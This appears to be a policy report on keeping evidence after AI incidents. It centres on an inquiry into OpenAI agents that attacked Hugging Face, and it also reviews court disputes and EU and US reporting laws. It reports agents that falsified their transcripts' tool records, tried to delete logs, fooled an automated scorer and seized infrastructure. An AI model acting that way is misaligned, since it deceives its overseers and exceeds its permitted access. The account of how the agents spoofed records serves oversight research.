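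This result came from the team's second visit, on 5 and 6 August. OpenAI at first preferred to publish with the gap acknowledged, because gathering everything would take too long, but on 12 August it offered a larger set. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the message board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team repeated its test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact actions that produced them. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

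The additional transcripts changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. With a nearly complete set, they could also trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and so work out how roughly 1,200 agents had organised themselves and how some 700 came to join the attack. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its published account would have been less detailed and probably more reassuring about concealment.

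The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. But the message board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so the researchers could use one to find gaps in the other. Hugging Face's logs provided another check, from outside OpenAI. For example, both the logs and the transcripts show that the agents' access ended on 13 July. Investigators can make such comparisons only if several kinds of record survive, including those that seem redundant.

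The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's list prices, or about $300 per transcript. Storing the transcripts costs very little by comparison, so a developer would save little money by deleting them.

### Gaps and falsified entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for points where a transcript happened to show the time, for instance because the agent had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. Those times must have been stored separately from the transcripts. Most of the estimates were quite accurate, but they are a weak basis for deciding which of two agents acted first.

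Other gaps came from resets of the containers in which the agents worked. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but any messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its own messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board. Some transcripts also end too early: for three of the 100 test messages, the agent's transcript stops between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message appeared. Allowing for both kinds of gap, the team estimated its coverage of the board's activity at a little over 90%.

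The falsified entries are a more serious problem for future inquiries. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that did not happen as recorded. A tool call is an agent's instruction to software and the result that comes back. In one test an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". By 11 July some agents could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran.

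All the falsifications the team found were small and obvious experiments. The agents had to set them up in steps that the transcript did record, and their reasoning discussed fooling the automated scorer but hardly ever fooling people. They also left the reasoning text alone, so the investigators could check the doctored entries against it. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might have tried to doctor that too, and the researchers concede that skilled falsification is by design hard to detect.

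OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the outside team was given. OpenAI's statement appears in a discussion of how its models had learned to cheat during training, so it may refer to other runs or other logs. If it covers the July runs, the two reports conflict on whether the main evidence is reliable. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

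Agents also tried to alter their existing transcripts. Many had seen an answer they were not supposed to have and wanted to remove the evidence. Some deleted log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded in altering its transcript by 13 July. This separation between the agents and the records of their actions was probably the most useful safeguard in the incident, though OpenAI does not seem to have designed it with an investigation in mind.

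The separation may not have lasted. On 13 July agents gained administrator rights over the rebuilt package server, and by 19 July they controlled the cluster it ran on. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so for about a week the agents may have been able to edit or delete messages that investigators later read. The team thinks significant tampering is unlikely, because agents in the transcripts it had sometimes tried to delete messages but never succeeded, and they had little reason to do so. But it had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most control, and says it cannot rule out tampering. OpenAI's responders were also disabling repositories on 20 July, and the published accounts do not establish whether they copied the board before or after that.

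Finally, the three researchers had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. They overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

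Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that might have encouraged it to cover for them. The obvious remedy is to have an unrelated model repeat the analysis, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 suggests. This is possible only if the transcripts still exist and the developer lets an outside model read them.

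### The model that nobody could run

The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model either. According to OpenAI's report, the company had shut down the work that used this family of models and locked the weights by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. It also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

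OpenAI therefore appears to have kept the weights. Locking them away was defensible, since the model had just helped to break into two companies, and it also protected the evidence from alteration. But for six days, during a company-wide emergency, OpenAI overlooked another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use. It found that checkpoint and shut it down on 29 July. Outsiders should not assume, then, that a developer's list of checkpoints is complete.

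Because of the lock-down, nobody outside OpenAI can test the explanations. The team could not put the research model back into a similar situation to see whether it would attack again, or go further. OpenAI reports that, in tests after the incident, the standing instructions and software of its commercial products made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It doesn't say whether it tested the research model. If it didn't, the result is weak evidence about the agents that did most of the damage.

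Outsiders could not examine the training records either. They have only OpenAI's summary, which includes a chart that covers "some part of training". OpenAI searched records of millions of past training and test runs and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also found cases in which training had rewarded a model for breaking into parts of its environment. These findings are the best evidence so far of why the agents behaved as they did, and the search shows that OpenAI had kept many records.

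Even the agents' original instructions have not been fully published. Forlini points out that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report, even though companies may adapt the benchmark's standard wording. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, saying that they told agents to use only one specified flaw in the target software and warned that other approaches would fail. That description is probably enough to rule out that OpenAI asked for the attack, but not enough for another laboratory to repeat the test.

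### Who set the terms

Critics of the inquiry objected most to its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from its last week. The period left out the first message boards, in May, and the days up to 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The terms also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were.

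The second complaint is about OpenAI's control over the published text. The team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The published report paraphrases some of the others. Critics argued that an inquiry is not independent if it relies on the company's goodwill for access, computing resources and future invitations, and that no other industry would call it independent. Some wanted the law to require companies to submit to investigation after incidents above a set severity.

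The researchers acknowledge that some of their editorial judgements were affected by the thought that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to those conclusions, except where they note it. They think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, twice invited them back to fix weaknesses they had pointed out, and made nine researchers available.

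The record supports the researchers on redaction more than on scope. OpenAI allowed them to publish findings about the agents' motives and the falsified transcripts that are hard to reconcile with its own report, and readers can see where most of the redactions are. The limits on scope did more damage because they excluded entire questions, including the one about training that matters most for preventing another attack. They also kept the team from examining the week when agents had the best opportunity to tamper with the evidence. Because the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, the precedent it sets is weakest for developers with more to hide, where it is most needed.

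### METR's framework for later inquiries

On 28 July, METR had published its own view of what such an inquiry needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations. In May, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. Few of those cases would justify weeks of work by outsiders, so METR's framework depends on someone sorting the serious cases from the rest.

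An investigation would first establish what happened: which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further. It would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it. The August inquiry covered most of the questions about what happened but almost none about the cause.

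| What METR's framework asks for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
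| For the deepest inquiries, retraining with some data removed | None |

METR suggests a narrow investigation first, to give the public the basic facts, and thinks a full one could take weeks or months. The evidence has to be kept at least that long. Transcripts and the final weights would be enough for the first three rows of the table. The last row requires much more, because retraining a model without part of its data requires the original data, the training code and a checkpoint from before the suspect stage. If a developer waits for the first findings before deciding what to keep, it may already have deleted the material needed to explain them.

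According to METR, Anthropic had also reported incidents in which agents escaped from their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and in September 2026 the company agreed to a METR investigation as well. Two of the leading developers have now accepted the principle that outsiders should examine such cases, but both did so voluntarily and after the incidents had happened.

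## Court disputes over OpenAI's chat logs and Tesla's crash data

The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. But a court can order a company to keep evidence and punish it if the evidence disappears. American courts have dealt with disputes over evidence in a copyright case that newspapers brought against OpenAI in New York, and in a Florida case over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

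### The duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit

In the United States, anyone who knows or should know that a lawsuit is coming must keep evidence that may be relevant to it. A letter threatening a claim can be enough to start this duty, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods. A company then issues a "litigation hold", which tells its staff to stop deleting the relevant files. England and Wales have a similar rule, and a company there must also take reasonable steps to stop outside suppliers from deleting records they hold for it, as Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains.

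Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence, known as spoliation. It applies only if a party should have kept the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the missing material was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

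This scheme works better for deliberate destruction, such as shredding documents, than for automatic deletion. A company that fails to stop a deletion schedule when it should may only have been careless, and carelessness is not enough for the harsher penalties.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They say OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the text. ChatGPT's output logs, which record its conversations with users, are evidence for the second claim. In January 2024 the Times asked OpenAI to preserve them. OpenAI described its retention policies in a letter the next month and kept deleting logs under those policies. The publishers raised the issue with the court a year later.

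Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside the conversations that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. By May 2025 OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of conversations. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, could not restore logs already deleted, but it directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

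The order covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs business customers received through OpenAI's API (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). OpenAI maintained that it did not control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise version.

In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review, and that the publishers had not shown what the deleted ones would add. It said that complying would require changes to its infrastructure and substantial engineering and computing, and would break its promises to hundreds of millions of people, including users who had deleted a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. The company denied deleting anything because of the lawsuit. According to The Decoder, it later added that keeping logs longer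 would increase the risk of a data breach.

Wang refused to reverse the order in a second *Order* (2025), three days after the first. Her main concern was that the surviving logs would be biased. She had earlier imagined a user who got round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the conversations. If such users delete more than others do, the surviving logs will understate the copying, even if there are billions of them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

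The same reasoning applies to AI incidents, since someone who has used a model to plan an attack has more reason than most to delete the conversation. But the judges were relying on a plausible guess. The court ordered a sampling of the deleted logs, but the results are redacted in the publishers' public filing.

Wang had said at a hearing in May that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public. The continuing duty lasted 136 days. On 9 October Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended it as of 26 September, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving logs from certain accounts, identified by their internet domains. To comply with privacy law, the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic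 Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

The publishers still had to win the right to read any of the logs. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, which was at most one in 500 of the conversations it held. The publishers accepted this sample as a first step. In October 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for the publishers' work and hand over only the matches.

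Wang rejected this proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. In a brief of 24 November asking for the order to be set aside, OpenAI (2025) said that by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, was potentially relevant. OpenAI called the handover one of the largest transfers of personal information a federal court had ever ordered.

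Wang refused to reconsider. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam* reports that she considered the conversations containing news articles relevant to the publishers' claims and the rest relevant to OpenAI's defences. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, based partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Stein affirmed Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

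By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. In March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as recently discovered.

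The publishers' experts had examined the training data under tighter conditions, on OpenAI's laptops in a closed room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines. Investigators who work on the developer's equipment therefore need to keep copies of their findings elsewhere.

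On 9 July 2026 the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also accuse it of telling the court for two years that it could not search its logs and training data for their articles, when it had already done so. They want the judge to treat substantial copying in ChatGPT's outputs as established, tell the jury so, and bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI answered on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

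Outsiders can't easily judge these accusations, because the public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony it relies on. The publishers seem to overstate at least one claim, that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. The 20 million conversations came from the same compressed storage, so compression made the logs slow and costly to retrieve but did not destroy them. The replaced conversations are more serious. Much depends on when OpenAI deleted the originals, because its continuing duty under Wang's order ended on 26 September 2025, though its ordinary duty to keep evidence for the lawsuit remained.

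### The crash data that Tesla could not find

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

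After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer gathers its data into one file, called a snapshot. Tesla can turn this into a video of what the system detected and what it was planning to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within moments and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did, which left Tesla's copy as the only one not due to be overwritten.

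About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data from the media unit and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that the computer had been running. An expert for the victims explained that switching on such a computer can start software updates, which put the stored data at risk.

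The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's search for the crash data. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. When they asked for the data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

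In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had stored them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs had brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who objected that this could destroy the evidence. After long negotiations the two sides reached an agreement, and he worked from an exact copy of the computer's storage. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

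The video he made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the company would never have hidden such helpful evidence, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. He said Tesla had believed it did not have the data, then found that it did. In an interview, he called the company's handling of it "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

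One of Tesla's own Autopilot engineers testified that somebody at the company had probably deliberately deleted the snapshot from its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found in April 2025 that Tesla had held the data on its servers all along, but she was not persuaded that it had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it. She called its failure to produce the data negligent and ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on obtaining and testing it. The plaintiffs had wanted her to decide the case against Tesla, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. She declined, partly because they now had everything they had asked for, with three months left before the trial. She relied on the part of Rule 37 about disobeying orders to produce evidence, rather than Rule 37(e), which covers only evidence that nobody can recover.

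In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, losing track of the snapshot hurt Tesla's case far more with the jury than it had with the judge.

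Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, and several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending that month.

### What lawsuits leave unprotected

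A duty to preserve evidence that begins only when someone expects to be sued comes too late for many AI records. A carmaker can expect a claim as soon as its car kills someone, but other harms take longer to notice. Nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect a lawsuit in May 2026, when its agents began leaving one another messages on a package server. A near miss may never lead to a claim, so the developer would have to keep records only if a separate law required it. Even an active lawsuit may not stop deletion quickly; more than sixteen months passed between the Times's complaint and Wang's order.

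The parties to a lawsuit enforce the duty to preserve evidence, and they have no obligation to consider anyone else's safety. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement. If they had accepted it, other Tesla drivers would probably never have seen the video. In New York, the publishers agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chat logs once they had enough for a copyright case, and neither side had to consider whether a safety investigator might want the same logs.

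Foreign investigators are worse off. A US court can order an American company to keep a European user's conversations, but the user's own country may require the company to delete them. OpenAI raised this conflict at the first hearing, so the October agreement excluded those users' conversations. That made sense in a dispute where American users' conversations could be used to settle the same questions. But after an incident that harmed people in Germany, the excluded conversations might be the most important ones, and a German investigator would have had no part in negotiating the exclusion.

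The Florida plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computers and that the car had not yet overwritten the data it had marked for deletion. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What a narrower order would have kept

When Wang refused to reconsider the preservation order in May 2025, she invited the parties to propose limits on it, or a way to find out whether the deleted conversations differed from the rest. A random sample could have shown whether they differed. Suppose OpenAI had kept one million deleted conversations, sealed and with identifying details removed, and erased the others on schedule. At the rates in its brief, about 10 to 60 of them would be relevant. If people who delete conversations were ten times as likely to have copied articles, the number would be 100 to 600, too large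 a difference to be explained by chance. The main difficulty would be removing the identifying details, as the 19 billion redactions suggest.

Sampling can show how often something happens, but a sample of one in a thousand will almost certainly miss any particular conversation. Investigators of an AI incident usually need the records of particular runs. An order for those records could name the model, accounts, machines and dates involved, and exclude other users' conversations.

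A developer's first search for the right records may miss many of them. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. A workable order might therefore require the developer to keep a wider set of logs for a few weeks, with nobody allowed to read them, while outsiders check its selection against another record. The developer could then delete the rest. The New York parties eventually reached a similar arrangement by agreeing on a list of accounts. But by then OpenAI had been under orders for four and a half months to set aside everyone else's deleted conversations too, and the agreement required it to keep those.

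## What current laws require developers to keep

The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit starts only when someone expects to be sued, and it serves only the parties. Legislators could fix both problems by writing a preservation duty into AI law before anything goes wrong. Most have written reporting duties instead. A reporting duty gives the authorities the developer's own account of an incident, often within days, but only a preservation duty requires the developer to keep the transcripts, logs and weights that someone else would need to check that account.

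### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a real preservation duty than the American state laws do. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in machinery. After a serious incident, the provider must notify the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

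The provider must then investigate, but Article 73(6) requires it to tell the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Act defines "serious incident" more narrowly than this report does. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's escape from its developer's control is not a serious incident under Article 73 unless it leads to one of these outcomes.

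The ban on alterations is also weaker than it looks. The provider has to notify the authority but doesn't need its permission, so it could start retraining the model the day after giving notice. The clause covers the system but does not mention logs, transcripts or training records. It also applies only to investigations. When OpenAI's responders reinstalled compromised machines after the Hugging Face attack, they were trying to get intruders out. A company in that position could argue that the clause does not apply because containment is not investigation. A regulator would reply that the clause exists to protect evidence, so it applies however the engineers describe their work.

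Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. The period must be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially those on data protection, can change it. The Act does not require the complete inputs and outputs of every component to be logged, though Ezell and colleagues consider these necessary for explaining what an agent did.

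Keeping logs for six months can preserve evidence of incidents that are detected late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September. A 30-day deletion schedule would have erased the July logs by then, but a six-month rule would have given investigators at least three more months to request them.

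Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the records of its quality management system and its declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states must also decide how these documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. The technical documentation describes how the provider designed, trained and tested the system, but it does not include the weights or the training data. The Act requires the provider to keep logs for only six months, and its ban on altering the system ends once the provider has notified an authority.

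Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, though they cannot examine data that the provider has already deleted. They can also demand the source code if other methods have failed and they need it to assess whether the system complies with the Act.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the retention rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably has little effect until the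 rules that define them apply.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which the Omnibus did not postpone. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Article 53 requires the developer to write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation, keep it up to date and provide it to the AI Office on request. Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market. A European authority can therefore obtain at least some record of how an American or Chinese developer trained its model, though only as a written description.

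Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". It does not set a reporting deadline or specify how long developers must keep their records.

The Code of Practice fills in those details. Developers may sign this document and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The Code's chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

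| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should cover the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, any safeguards that failed and the root cause. The developer must keep documentation of all this for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

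Five years is a useful period, but the Code applies it only to the information the developer has gathered about the incident. A company could reasonably claim to comply by keeping its report, root-cause analysis and the transcripts it had selected as relevant. The Hugging Face inquiry showed why this is risky. If OpenAI had kept only its first selection for five years and deleted the rest, it could have argued that it had followed the Code, and outsiders would probably never have found the falsified transcripts.

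Article 91 also lets the Commission request a company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

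These are the strongest powers that any law considered here gives an outside body over a frontier model, but they do not include the power to order a company to preserve evidence. A request for a file may deter a company from deleting it, since an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. But a company that deleted the file on its ordinary schedule a week before the request can truthfully answer that it does not have it.

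### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but whether the EU AI Act required it to is debatable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that the Act probably did, after resolving several obstacles to that reading.

The first obstacle is the definition of a serious incident. Its drafters wrote it for AI systems, and legislators did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. The attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, so the only remaining ground for a report was "serious harm to property". Property here seems to mean physical objects, in which case the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

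The Commission reads the definition more broadly. In its guidelines, serious incidents also include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters. LawAI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be unwise to ignore its reading.

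Whether the Act applies also depends on which model was involved. The Act generally covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI says it did not intend to release the research model behind most of the agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July 2026, after the incident began but before the break-in at Hugging Face. In LawAI's view, Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act. If so, the report also had to cover the research model, because leaving out the model behind most of the agents would omit much of the relevant information.

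That argument is persuasive for July 2026, but it depends on the coincidence that OpenAI did not run the test entirely on the research model. If it had, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful, although the attack would probably have been just as serious. Outsiders also know least about unreleased models.

OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, so the Code's five-day limit would have run out on 25 July. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing that deadline, because the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

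In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

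In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

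Virkkunen spoke three months after the attack. OpenAI still had the transcripts in August, when outside researchers read them. If it had deleted them in September, it is unclear which European rule that would have broken. The strongest candidate is the Code's five-year clause, but OpenAI could have argued that it complied by keeping its report.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on incidents involving frontier models, the most capable models currently available. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because it makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and leaves the public to judge. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

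All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

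The California law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident (MultiState, 2025).

In California, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred.

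Under California's SB 53, a developer's incident report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the incident involved internal use of the model and a "short and plain" description. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Other state agencies, including the California Department of Justice, could use their general investigative powers.

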